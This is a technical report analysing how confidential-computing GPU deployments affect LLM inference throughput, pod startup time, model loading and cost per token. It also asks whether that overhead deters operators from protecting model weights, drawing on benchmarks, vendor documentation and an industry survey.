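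Ordinary servers speed up cache transfers between machines with GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read and write GPU memory directly. Without it, as *A Photonic-CXL Memory Appliance for Scalable KV Cache Management in LLM Inference* (2026) explains, the CPU first copies the cache into its own memory, the network card sends it from there, and the receiving machine does the same in reverse. Confidential mode blocks GPUDirect RDMA, so every transfer takes this longer route, and both copies between CPU and GPU go through the slow encrypted path.

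A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model stores about 0.33 MB of KV cache per token, or 2.6 GB for an 8,000-token prompt. A 400-gigabit network card with direct access would send that in about 0.05 seconds. Encrypted copies at 10 GB per second take 0.26 seconds at each end, so the whole transfer would take nearly 0.6 seconds if the steps ran one after another. It could take longer because the guest also has to encrypt the network traffic and copy it through its own bounce buffers. A server that splits the model across several GPUs can reduce the time by copying from all of them at once, with a CPU core for each, and by overlapping some of the steps.

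Nobody seems to have measured the real figure. Asad and Grunseid describe the problem but left it out of their tests, and *The Serialized Bridge* did not test it either. The serving results above all come from single machines.

Smaller operators may not need to split the two phases. According to *RAPID-Serve*, splitting them can be counterproductive with only one or a few machines, and it helps less for small models and for workloads with long answers.

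An operator could also split the phases between GPUs in the same machine and send the cache over NVLink. *The Serialized Bridge* reports 510 GB per second between two B300s in one confidential VM, fast enough to move the 2.6 GB in about 5 milliseconds. With NVLink turned off, however, NVIDIA's communication library fell back to an ordinary network connection at about 10 MB per second. At that speed, the same transfer would take more than four minutes.

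### Which multi-GPU setups Kata pods support

NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for version 1.0.0, the first general release of its Kata-based design, list multi-GPU support for H100, H200 and B200 servers on both SEV-SNP and TDX. A preview of the notes for version 1.1.0 adds the B300. A pod can use only one RTX Pro 6000.

The operator uses the pod's specification to request all the hardware. The example in NVIDIA's *Deploy Confidential Containers* lists eight GPUs and four NVSwitch chips. Hopper machines also need the Protected PCIe setting, which reserves the switches for that one pod. Blackwell machines use the normal confidential mode.

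A multi-GPU pod has to take every GPU in the machine. This limit comes from the Kata design, not the GPUs. *The Serialized Bridge* describes two confidential VMs running at the same time on one B300 machine, each with its own two GPUs. Under Kata, an operator who wants the narrower split that did well in the MiniMax and Kimi tests would have to run two four-GPU servers inside one eight-GPU pod. That works for a single tenant, but the processor wouldn't isolate the two servers from each other.

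The rules for single-GPU pods are less clear. In the release notes, only the multi-GPU case requires one VM for all GPUs, but NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* page applies the same rule to single-GPU passthrough. Read literally, that page would rule out running eight single-GPU pods on one machine, so an operator planning this should check with NVIDIA first.

All the multi-GPU serving tests used Intel processors, so AMD machines should have a trial run before anyone relies on them for multi-GPU serving. In a January 2026 post on NVIDIA's developer forum, *Only 4/8 GPUs can be initialized with AMD SEV-SNP and NVIDIA PPCIe*, a user reported that half of the GPUs in a plain SEV-SNP VM failed to start. The machine had eight H20s, a Hopper model that isn't on NVIDIA's list for Kata pods. All eight GPUs started after the user turned off both SEV-SNP and Protected PCIe.

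## Time to load and replace a model in a GPU pod

A confidential GPU pod with a large model probably takes about ten minutes to start in the cloud, compared with five or six for an ordinary container on a machine that is already running. Nobody seems to have published a timing of the whole launch, so this estimate is a sum of figures from several systems. Booting the VM, downloading the image and starting the inference engine take up most of the ten minutes. Encrypting the weights on their way to the GPU adds only 11 to 37 seconds.

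### A timeline for one launch

Because Kata attaches the GPU when it launches the VM, the host has to prepare both the GPU and the guest's memory before the guest can boot. The inference server can start only after the guest has loaded the NVIDIA drivers, passed attestation and downloaded the container image. The server then reads the model's weights and copies them to the GPU.

The table covers a 70-billion-parameter model with 140 GB of weights, in a VM with 200 GB of memory. The first row is for a complete VM boot. The next three rows are for parts of a boot on other systems, so they shouldn't be added to the first.

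| Step | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Booting a VM with an H100 on Azure | About 4 min | Measured for a confidential pod |
| Part of boot: reserving and pinning 200 GB of memory | 9–41 s | Estimated from an ordinary VM |
| Part of boot: mapping the GPU's memory window | Under 1 ms to 43 s | Measured or calculated from other VMs |
| Part of boot: accepting 64 GB of memory | About 30 s | Measured in a TDX VM |
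| Attesting the CPU and GPU | 1.2 s | Measured in a confidential VM |
| Pulling a 14 GB image | 141 s | Measured with an ordinary container |
| Reading the weights from an encrypted disk | 34 s | Estimated from a confidential VM |
| Copying the weights to the GPU | 14–40 s | Estimated from a confidential VM |
| Starting vLLM | 176 s | Measured in an ordinary container |

The four-minute boot time is a developer's rough figure from *Downstream*, an entry in Red Hat's issue tracker. Red Hat's software gives each pod on Azure its own cloud VM, so the figure probably includes the time Azure takes to find and start a machine. An ordinary container would also have to wait if the cluster had to add a machine first, which would narrow the gap.

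A pod on the operator's own hardware may boot much faster. NVIDIA's deployment guide shows a small GPU test pod running ten seconds after it was created. That is sample output and may not be typical, since in the Phoeniqs test the guest kernel was still setting up a device after 9.7 seconds.

### Slow boots with large memory and large GPUs

A passed-through device can write to a VM's memory at any moment, so the host normally pins an ordinary VM's memory before the VM starts. *Slow VFIO guest startup* (2024) describes 2019 tests on a VM with 1.2 TB of memory. The host took 6 seconds to prepare the VM without a passed-through device and 253 seconds with one. A single thread did the work, so the time grew in proportion to the VM's memory. Using 1 GB pages cut the 253 seconds to 59.

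Fragmented memory made the delay worse. A smaller VM started in 12 seconds just after the host booted, but took about 175 seconds when the tester restarted it later. Timing only the first launch on a fresh machine could miss this slowdown. QEMU and Linux have since improved, and the 2024 update to the post reports much faster starts on Ubuntu 24.04, but gives no new measurements.

A confidential VM may have less memory to pin, because the GPU can reach only the memory that the guest shares with the host. But with older versions of QEMU, the host needed twice as much memory as its VMs could use, according to NVIDIA's operations guide from late 2025. QEMU 10.1 fixed this, and Ubuntu 25.10, the host system that NVIDIA specifies for Kata GPU pods, includes the fix.

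Mapping the GPU's own memory can cause an even longer delay. The host has to map a large window of addresses through which other devices can reach that memory. Older Linux kernels did this in 4 KB pieces, about eight million for a 32 GB window. Augustin (2025), in *[SRU][P][PATCH 0/6] vfio*, reported that VMs with such large-window GPUs took several minutes to initialize.

Several reports describe the same kind of delay in ordinary VMs:

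- Red Hat's *Long Boot Times for VMs with GPUs in OpenShift Container Platform 4.19* gives boot times of roughly 10 to 30 minutes. Red Hat lists the problem as having a verified solution.
- MisterDeeds, in *VM loses console output & slow boot with PCI passthrough*, reported about 10 minutes with GPUs attached and 20 seconds without. The software versions date the post to around early 2025.
- In the same forum thread, a user with four H200s in one VM waited more than 30 minutes on Proxmox but about 5 on Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9, with identical hardware. Larger memory pages made no difference, which suggests that the GPU windows caused the delay and not the guest's memory.

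A 2025 kernel fix maps the window in pieces of up to 1 GB. Williamson, in *[SRU][P][PATCH 6/6] vfio/type1*, reports that the time to map a 32 GB window fell from about one second to under a millisecond. The slowdown disappeared in Augustin's test on NVIDIA H100 and A100 servers. Ubuntu's developers added the fix to their 25.04 kernel in June 2025.

The kernel fix doesn't help on every platform. In July 2026, Yang (2026), in *[PATCH] hw/vfio*, measured 8.5 seconds to map a 64 GB window. The guest turned the window off and on while booting, so the host mapped it three to five times, taking 26 to 43 seconds in total. Yang proposed a change to QEMU, but Williamson replied that the platform should support the larger mappings instead. Confidential pods use the same host code to attach a GPU, so an operator should check for the kernel fix before blaming encryption for a slow boot.

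Accepting memory is the part of the delay unique to confidential VMs. According to *TD guest boot up slowly with huge resource*, a TDX VM with 64 GB took about 30 seconds longer to boot than expected. The report is undated, but its QEMU version came out in 2023. A companion report, *lazy_accept is not enabled*, shows that this VM accepted all its memory at the start, although it could have accepted memory as programs needed it. The delay works out to 0.47 seconds per gigabyte, close to the 0.33–0.43 seconds that Misono and colleagues measured for the first use of memory.

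Newer software seems to have shortened the wait. In the later tests by Misono and colleagues, a 64 GB TDX VM took about 13 seconds longer to boot than an ordinary one. But accepting memory later only postpones the work. If a server reads 140 GB of weights into memory that the guest hasn't used yet, acceptance could add 46 to 60 seconds on one thread. A loader that reuses a small buffer would avoid most of this delay.

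### Image pulls and Kubernetes timeouts

Large images can make a confidential pod fail before it starts. For an ordinary pod, containerd downloads the image before creating the container, and the kubelet's usual two-minute limit doesn't apply to downloads. In a confidential pod, the guest downloads the image while Kata is creating the container. The limit does apply to container creation, so the kubelet may time out and remove the pod while its image is still downloading normally.

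For this reason, NVIDIA's early-access guide told operators to raise the kubelet's timeout, `runtimeRequestTimeout`, above five minutes. The newer guide suggests 20 minutes. NVIDIA's *Configure Image Pull Timeouts* lists two other timeouts, one for container creation in the Kata runtime and one for image downloads in the Kata agent. Both are already set to 20 minutes, so the kubelet's timeout expires first by default.

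In a Microsoft employee's benchmark, downloading and unpacking a 14 GB vLLM image from a registry in the same cloud region took 141 seconds for an ordinary container (robcronin, 2026, *Dissecting LLM Container Cold-Start*). At that rate, a two-minute limit allows an image of about 12 GB, a five-minute limit about 30 GB and a twenty-minute limit about 119 GB. A 140 GB model packed into the image would exceed even the twenty-minute limit, so weights of that size are better kept outside the image.

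Clusters that use CRI-O instead of containerd also had a four-minute limit on creating a container, about as long as the H100 machine on Azure took to boot. Red Hat therefore tracked work to make the limit configurable upstream, and has marked the work as done.

A longer timeout prevents the failure but doesn't speed up the download. Leaving the weights uncompressed is a simple way to shorten the pull, because gzip barely shrinks them and adds a decompression step. In robcronin's test with llama.cpp, a lightweight inference engine, an uncompressed image cut the pull from 88 to 56 seconds. For vLLM, the pull was only 11 seconds shorter.

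On-demand image loading worked well in the DSec test, but it can also slow startup. With Nydus, which fetches parts of an image as programs read them, llama.cpp answered its first request after 78 seconds instead of 139. But vLLM took more than 900 seconds to start because it reads so many Python and CUDA files.

### Loading 140 GB of weights

Once the server is running, it loads the weights from disk into guest memory and then copies them to the GPU. At the speeds Asad and Grunseid measured on a B200, copying 140 GB to the GPU takes 2.7 seconds without protection (51.6 GB/s), and 14 seconds (10 GB/s) or 40 seconds (3.5 GB/s) with it. Sommer and colleagues measured the disk speeds in the next table on a different machine, so the totals are estimates.

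| Setup | Disk read | GPU copy | One after the other | Fully overlapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VM, unencrypted disk | 10 s | 2.7 s | 13 s | 10 s |
| Confidential VM, LUKS disk, faster copy | 34 s | 14 s | 48 s | 34 s |
| Confidential VM, LUKS disk, slower copy | 34 s | 40 s | 74 s | 40 s |

Overlapping means the server copies one part of the model to the GPU while it reads the next part from disk. In the second row, the GPU copy therefore adds no time, and the encrypted disk determines the load time. Faster encryption for the GPU would not speed up loading unless the disk also became faster.

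Some evidence suggests that overlapping works in practice. Martínez Ibarra and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Mohan, Ye and colleagues that tested an H100 under TDX. In that study, pipelining, a form of overlapping, let larger models match their unprotected speed.

Encrypting on several CPU cores, as Tan and colleagues did with modified libraries, would also speed up the copy. Spreading the model across GPUs has the same effect without new software, because the driver uses a separate core for each GPU. At 10 GB per second per GPU, copying the model to four GPUs would take 3.5 seconds.

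### Starting the inference engine

Even the slowest copy in the example is short compared with vLLM's startup. In robcronin's test on an A100, vLLM took about 176 seconds to start up after the container started, for a model with only 8 billion parameters and 4.9 GB of weights. Copying those weights at 3.5 GB per second would take 1.4 seconds.

The rest of the time goes to preparing the engine. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work*, timed each stage on ordinary servers. Models with 1 to 14 billion parameters took 57 to 85 seconds to start, and loading the weights accounted for 5–11% of that. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the main stages were:

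| Stage | Time (s) |
|---|---|
| Starting the first process | 7.5 |
| Starting the engine and inspecting the model | 17.2 |
| Loading the weights | 6.9 |
| Compiling the model | 24.4 |
| Measuring how much memory is left for the KV cache | 12.6 |
| Other work, mainly recording CUDA graphs | 5.7 |
| Total | 74.3 |

Confidential mode should lengthen these stages only a little. Kim and colleagues cite an analysis by Kabakibo and colleagues, which found that the CPU limits vLLM's startup. If the CPU work slows by 3–7%, as in most CPU inference tests, a 176-second startup would take 5 to 12 seconds longer. Slower GPU memory allocation and kernel submissions could add more, but none of the studies measured this stage in confidential mode.

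A confidential pod could lose more time by repeating startup work that an ordinary server caches. vLLM saves its compiled code to disk for the next start, and robcronin gives a time of 45 to 60 seconds for restarts that use cached startup work. Kata Containers' documentation lists ephemeral container storage as a feature of its confidential GPU setup, so a new pod would probably start without the cached files.

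The operator can avoid this by building the files into the container image. For the Qwen model, the compiled code took up only 34 MB and saved 27 seconds. Another 748 bytes of information about the model saved 10 seconds. The image also needs a signature or similar check, because anyone who altered the compiled code could make it leak data.

Kim and colleagues' CAIRN system keeps weights and startup files in memory shared by several servers. It also keeps processes ready with all model-independent setup done. Startup fell to 11–21 seconds. A confidential pod couldn't use the shared memory in its current form, because other machines can read and change it, but the ready processes would work inside a pod that is already running.

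### Swapping models on one GPU

Copy time matters most when a server keeps its engine running but often changes the model. Martínez Ibarra and colleagues tested this case in a plain VM with one H100. The server held one model at a time, either Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 7B or Granite 7B, with files of 16 to 27 GB. Each run lasted 20 minutes. Answers had 50 tokens, so the GPU did little work for each request.

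Requests arrived in one of three patterns with the same average rate: at irregular intervals, in bursts separated by quiet periods, or at a rate that rose to a peak and then fell. The server kept a queue for each model and had to finish requests within 40, 60 or 80 seconds.

| Time limit | Finished in time, protection off | Finished in time, protection on |
|---|---|---|
| 40 s | 70% | 50% |
| 60 s | 85% | 70% |
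| 80 s | Over 90% | Over 90% |

Bursts caused the longest delays with or without protection. The study compared four ways of deciding when to run a batch. Choosing smaller batches based on the arrival rate, with a limit on waiting time, met the most deadlines. Waiting for the most efficient batch size for the GPU gave much higher throughput. Operators therefore have to choose between fewer swaps and shorter waits, and slower loading makes that choice harder.

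Once a model was loaded, requests ran at the same rate with and without protection, so the 31–41% loss of throughput came from swapping models. Unloading a model took at most 0.01 seconds. The paper shows loading times only in a chart, but its other numbers allow an estimate. The GPU spent less than half its time on inference in both modes, and that share was about 1.5 times as large without protection. If the GPU spent the rest of its time loading models, each load took roughly 1.5 to 2 times as long with protection.

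The loss applies to a demanding case. The three models' files total 60 GB and the H100 had 80 GB of memory, so a different server might have kept all three loaded, though with less room for large batches. Longer answers would also reduce the share of time spent swapping models.

Operators with too many models to fit on one GPU can keep the weights in the guest's CPU memory. Swapping models then doesn't require reading and decrypting weights from disk. Copying a 16 GB model to the GPU would take 1.6 seconds at 10 GB per second, or 4.6 seconds at 3.5 GB per second. The VM needs enough memory to hold every model, and the tenants sharing it must trust each other.

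Replacing a model inside a running pod avoids another boot and image pull, as long as the NVIDIA driver stays loaded. When the last GPU program exits, the driver normally shuts down and destroys the encryption keys it shares with the GPU. The GPU must then be reset before it can set up a new secure session. In its operations guide, NVIDIA tells operators to turn on persistence mode, which keeps the driver running between programs.

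### Scaling from zero

A ten-minute startup takes 0.05% of a server's time if the server runs for two weeks. But if the operator stops the server whenever it has no requests, the next user has to wait for a complete startup before the first token arrives.

An ordinary vLLM server already starts too slowly to be launched on demand in an interactive service. The launch in robcronin's test took 317 seconds, including the image pull, and the post gives 30 seconds as an example of what such a service might allow. The operator therefore has to keep a server running with or without confidentiality. Confidentiality could change that decision for a well-optimized service whose ordinary server starts in 11 to 21 seconds, as with CAIRN, because even a one-minute VM boot would put the confidential version well over 30 seconds.

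Extra startup time costs little by comparison. At robcronin's price of $3–4 per hour for a GPU machine, the extra four and a half minutes in the cloud estimate cost $0.23–0.30 per launch. An operator who starts 50 pods every morning would pay about $11–15 more per day. Keeping one idle GPU machine running all day to avoid the wait would cost $72–96.

Sudden traffic makes startup less predictable. *Breaking the Ice* (2026) notes that cloud providers often start many new model servers at once to handle a spike. *HydraServe* (2025) describes how servers starting on the same machine compete for its network connection, which can make downloads extremely slow. Confidential pods add to this competition because they can't share an image download.

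Spare GPUs elsewhere in the cluster may not help quickly either. According to NVIDIA's guide, switching a GPU in or out of confidential mode takes one to two minutes. A machine set up for confidential containers can't run ordinary GPU containers, so an operator with both kinds of workload needs spare capacity for each.

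## Whether the overhead deters deployments that protect model weights

There is little evidence that slower inference stops operators from hiding model weights from the host. A well-tuned server costs about 3% more per token with this protection, which is less than the surcharge Google adds for a confidential GPU. In a survey of IT leaders, about a fifth named performance as an obstacle, while more than four-fifths named attestation. The slowdown probably matters more to operators who run unmodified software or need several machines for one model.

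### What deterrence would look like

The best evidence that overhead deters deployments would be an operator's report of rejecting a confidential server because of the performance loss measured in testing. No operator seems to have published one, but companies rarely write about trials they abandon. The available evidence comes from surveys, statements by AI developers, and cases where someone protected only part of a workload because full protection was too slow.

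Chrapek and colleagues report that most earlier systems for protecting machine-learning models kept only part of the model in a protected environment, and that their designers gave poor performance as the reason. One of them, Slalom, sent a network's linear layers, which do most of the arithmetic, to an unprotected GPU. GPUs had no confidential mode then, so full protection meant running everything on the CPU. When Chrapek and colleagues ran the whole of Llama 2 7B on a confidential H100, throughput fell by only 4–8%. At least on a single GPU, designers now have much less reason to leave part of a model unprotected.

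Companies that sell protected computing expect buyers to care about speed. Verma and Drean write that people often ask Tinfoil how much overhead to expect, and NVIDIA promises in the title of its benchmark post that security "won't slow you down". Asad and Grunseid argue that most operators would give up confidentiality if it halved throughput. That is plausible, but they offer no data on what operators have chosen.

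### From lost throughput to cost per token

If a GPU costs the same per hour with and without protection, losing a share *L* of throughput raises the cost per token by

*L* / (1 − *L*).

A 3% loss of throughput raises the cost per token by 3.1%, and a 35% loss raises it by 54%. For example, if a machine costs $6.98 an hour and generates 2,000 tokens per second without protection, a million tokens cost $0.97. They cost $1.00 with a 3% loss and $1.49 with a 35% loss.

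Using a confidential machine may also change the hourly price, though it doesn't have to on Azure. CloudPrice's *Standard_NCC40ads_H100_v5*, a page on a price-tracking site, lists the confidential H100 machine at $6.98 an hour in the East US 2 region. Holori's *Azure standard nc40adsh100 v5 Price* gives the same figure for the ordinary version in East US. The match is only approximate evidence, because the regions differ and the confidential machine costs $7.89 in two other regions. Holori also mislabels the GPU as a much older K80, so an operator should confirm both prices with Azure.

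Google Cloud's *Confidential VM pricing* lists a surcharge of $0.98 per hour for each H100, plus small charges for virtual CPUs and memory. For a machine the size of Azure's, with 40 virtual CPUs and 320 GiB of memory, the surcharge would total $1.15 an hour. That is 17% of a $6.98 hourly base price, or more than five times the added cost of a 3% throughput loss. It would be 29% of a $4 base price. Google could lower the surcharge without changing the technology.

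Slow starts add to the cost when traffic grows quickly, because the operator needs enough spare servers to handle the growth while new ones start. Suppose traffic can grow by 1% of its current level each minute. If an ordinary server takes 5.5 minutes to start, the operator needs about 5.5% spare capacity. A confidential pod that takes ten minutes requires 10%, which makes the fleet 4.3% larger. An operator with steady or predictable traffic can avoid this cost by starting servers early.

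These costs multiply. The table combines them for a tuned server and an untuned one, using the 17% premium as an example.

| Server and traffic | Throughput loss | Extra fleet for slow starts | Price premium | Rise in cost per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned, steady | 3% | None | None | 3% |
| Tuned, fast-growing | 3% | 4.3% | None | 7% |
| Tuned, fast-growing | 3% | 4.3% | 17% | 25% |
| Untuned, steady | 35% | None | None | 54% |
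| Untuned, fast-growing | 35% | 4.3% | 17% | 87% |

A rise of 3% or 7% is unlikely to deter a company from protecting a valuable model. A rise of 54% could, but most of it comes from software that the operator can change.

The value of that change depends on the size of the fleet. At $6.98 an hour, 100 GPUs cost about $6.1 million a year. Making up for a 3% loss would take three more GPUs, at about $190,000 a year, while a 35% loss would take 54 more, at $3.3 million. An operator of that size can easily justify paying engineers to patch the inference server. A small team with one GPU would save only about $31,000 a year, and might give up after a disappointing first test of unmodified software.

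The calculation also assumes that more GPUs are for sale. A developer with a fixed supply would have to serve fewer tokens and would lose any income from the rest.

### What IT leaders name as obstacles

The market-research firm IDC surveyed 600 IT leaders in July 2025. *Unlocking the Future of Data Security* (Bues, 2025) reports which obstacles to confidential computing they named, with more than one answer allowed.

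| Obstacle | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Validating attestation | 84.5% |
| Niche technology with few proven uses | 77.7% |
| Lack of skilled staff | 74.7% |
| Inconsistent cloud services that lock customers in | 68.2% |
| Lack of standards | 62.2% |
| Slower computing | 21.3% |

The survey is the most direct evidence that overhead is not the main deterrent, but it covered confidential computing in general, and many respondents probably had databases or other CPU workloads in mind. They worked at organizations with 500 to 10,000 employees across 15 industries, so the results show little about AI laboratories. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group that promotes the technology, paid for the study.

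Performance may also rank low because operators measure it late. Only 18% of respondents had confidential computing in production, while 57% were testing it. A team that hasn't got attestation working yet won't have measured its throughput under full load.

Even the adoption figures need some caution. A combined 75% of respondents said they were using or testing the technology, but only 73% said they were familiar or very familiar with it, so some of the testing must have been fairly limited.

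Overhead alone can't explain why adoption of confidential computing differs between industries, because the hardware slows a given program by the same amount in a bank as in a shop. In financial services, 37% of respondents had the technology in production, compared with 29% in healthcare, 21% in government and 8% in the remaining industries. Banks handle more sensitive data and face stricter rules. In the whole sample, 77% said the European Union's digital resilience rules for financial firms made them more likely to consider confidential computing.

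### Services and products in use

Tinfoil shows that a company can run an inference business despite the overhead. Verma and Drean write that it serves every model from a protected environment and incurs the performance penalty on every token. But Tinfoil's customers come to it for privacy, so they don't include operators who decided that protection was too slow, and Tinfoil's existence doesn't show how many such operators there are.

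Red Hat's releases show when supported software became available. With version 1.12 of OpenShift sandboxed containers, its Kata-based product, Red Hat made confidential containers on bare metal generally available. That covered only pods without GPUs. According to Red Hat's *Deploying confidential containers on bare-metal servers*, H100 support on bare metal was still a Technology Preview, which Red Hat doesn't recommend for production, and H100 support on Azure was at the even earlier Developer Preview stage. (A notice in the same guide still calls all bare-metal support a preview, but the guide's support table and the release announcement agree that it isn't.)

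In the next release, version 1.13, Red Hat made confidential GPU containers on bare metal generally available and added multi-GPU support for NVIDIA's DGX B200 on TDX. It also moved confidential GPUs on Azure up to Technology Preview.

A company that runs only fully supported software therefore had to wait for 1.13 before using Red Hat's GPU pods in production, however fast they were. Low use before that release isn't evidence that overhead deterred operators. General availability doesn't show that many customers have accepted the pods' speed either, because it means only that Red Hat will support the product.

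Red Hat's main production example is DBS Bank in Singapore, which uses confidential containers to hold customers' digital assets. The example shows that a large bank found the containers practical, but a custody system has very different performance needs from a language model.

To isolate the effect of performance, someone would have to offer the same service with and without protection, at known speeds and prices, and record which customers chose. Azure comes close if its standard and confidential H100 machines cost the same in some regions. Microsoft could compare how many customers rent each one and ask those who stopped using the confidential one why they left.

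### Hiding weights and hiding prompts

Evidence about confidential inference often concerns users' privacy rather than the model's security. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, treats these as independent goals that need separate designs. The throughput loss is about the same for both, because the processor and GPU protect everything in the confidential VM. The goals differ in who benefits and what those parties would do without the protection.

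Tinfoil and the AI developer Cohere both aim to protect users. Cohere's *Security Model* states that its encrypted service should prevent the infrastructure provider, the model provider and Cohere itself from reading prompts or responses during inference. The models in Tinfoil's benchmarks are open-weight, so their developers gain nothing by hiding weights that anyone can download. Both companies accept the overhead, which is good evidence about the value of private prompts but weaker evidence about how much overhead a developer would accept to protect a secret model.

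NVIDIA has published a design for protecting weights on a customer's own hardware, including a version for confidential containers on Kubernetes. In NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the developer ships an encrypted model and decides which software may receive the key after attestation. The customer controls the input data, where the answers go and what is logged. Operators of the machines never see the weights but can still switch the machines off. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes a similar design.

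In this arrangement, the customer pays for the GPUs and bears the overhead, while the developer's weights are protected. The customer can't choose to run the same model faster without protection, because the developer wouldn't hand over readable weights. The realistic alternative is to buy tokens through the developer's API. A 3% loss would hardly affect that comparison, but a 35% loss might, depending on the API's price and how busy the customer keeps its GPUs.

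NVIDIA notes that frontier laboratories currently protect their models by serving them through cloud APIs, so customers never receive the weights. A developer that is satisfied with the security of its own servers and cloud providers has less to gain from hiding weights from the host, and might decline confidential computing even if it had no overhead.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic report that RAND, a research organization, strongly recommends confidential computing, when it is available, at the top two of its five security levels for model weights. These levels, SL4 and SL5, are meant to withstand attackers ranging from state-sponsored groups to the most capable nation-states. The forum post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* argues that one protected system could both keep users' queries private and help laboratories reach SL5.

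These statements show that some people who work on AI security support the idea, including at one leading laboratory. *Confidential Inference Systems* sets out principles for building such a system, but its publication doesn't show that the laboratory uses them for its own models.

### Security limits and operational work

RAND's recommendation has conditions that current products may not meet. As Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarize them, the protected environment must resist physical attacks, generate and store the weights' encryption key itself, and run only code specified, audited and signed in advance. But NVIDIA's threat model lists physical attacks and side channels (leaks through clues such as timing) among the threats its design doesn't stop. A laboratory worried about nation-states could reasonably decide that the protection is too weak, regardless of its speed.

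Managing the encryption key is also difficult. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to keep it. A cloud provider's key service is the easiest, but an attacker who took over the developer's cloud account could change the access rules and decrypt the model. A key service on the developer's own machine avoids this, but the developer has to build it securely and ensure that it checks attestation correctly. For SL4 and SL5, the key service has to run inside the protected environment, which may have no permanent storage to preserve the key through a restart.

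Everyone involved must also trust the program that handles the decrypted weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend letting all parties audit its source code and making the build reproducible, so that each party can compile the code and get an identical program. Few teams already build their inference software this way, and the work of doing so is separate from any loss in throughput.

According to Red Hat's installation guide, administrators setting up attestation for TDX have to deploy a service that stores Intel's certificates, register each machine, and run another service on each one to produce signed reports. They also have to back up the certificate database themselves. If they lose it without a backup, they must reset part of the processor's security settings in the BIOS. Red Hat has since automated some of this setup, which suggests it was a burden for customers.

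Administrators following the guide must also block the command that runs programs inside a running container, because anyone who could use the command could read the protected data. That command is also one of the usual ways to investigate a fault, and GPU profilers are restricted as well, so engineers may take longer to fix a confidential server even when it runs at nearly full speed.

Suitable hardware isn't always available either. Microsoft lists only one family of confidential GPU machines on Azure, based on the H100. According to CloudPrice, that machine has a single GPU with 94 GB of memory, too little for a 70-billion-parameter model with 16-bit weights. On an operator's own servers, NVIDIA's first general release for Kata pods supports only a few processor generations and a single version of Ubuntu. A company with older servers or a different operating system would have to switch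 first.

Superuser's account of a 2025 talk by NVIDIA's Zvonko Kaiser similarly concludes that the hardware is ready and the remaining work is in software, standards and operations. NVIDIA has an interest in calling its hardware ready, but the IDC survey suggests the same.

### Where speed could still decide

Overhead is most likely to deter operators who run unmodified software. Verma and Drean point out that inference engines need to be adapted, contrary to the frequent claim by NVIDIA and others that confidential computing works without changes to the application. An operator who believes that claim, installs stock vLLM and sees a loss of 30% or more could easily blame the hardware and give up. If this happens often, improving the engines' standard releases would increase adoption more than faster hardware would.

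Large deployments have a harder problem because their models may not fit on one machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic estimate that today's largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters. A machine with eight B200s has about 1.46 TB of usable GPU memory, enough for a trillion 8-bit parameters and a sizeable KV cache. A model with two trillion 8-bit parameters would need at least two such machines.

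Traffic between those machines has to go through the CPUs, which is slower. Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 GB per second between confidential H100 machines in the cloud, compared with 40 GB per second between ordinary ones. They also say that encrypting the network traffic can add up to 90% overhead. Better placement of the model could hide some of the delay, but a developer that depends on fast links between machines has good reason to hesitate.

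A developer that serves its models across several machines may also own the weights most worth stealing, so the small losses measured on single machines are a poor guide to whether the largest laboratories would accept the overhead. To find out, a laboratory would need to test its own multi-machine service with protection on and compare the overhead with that of its existing defenses.
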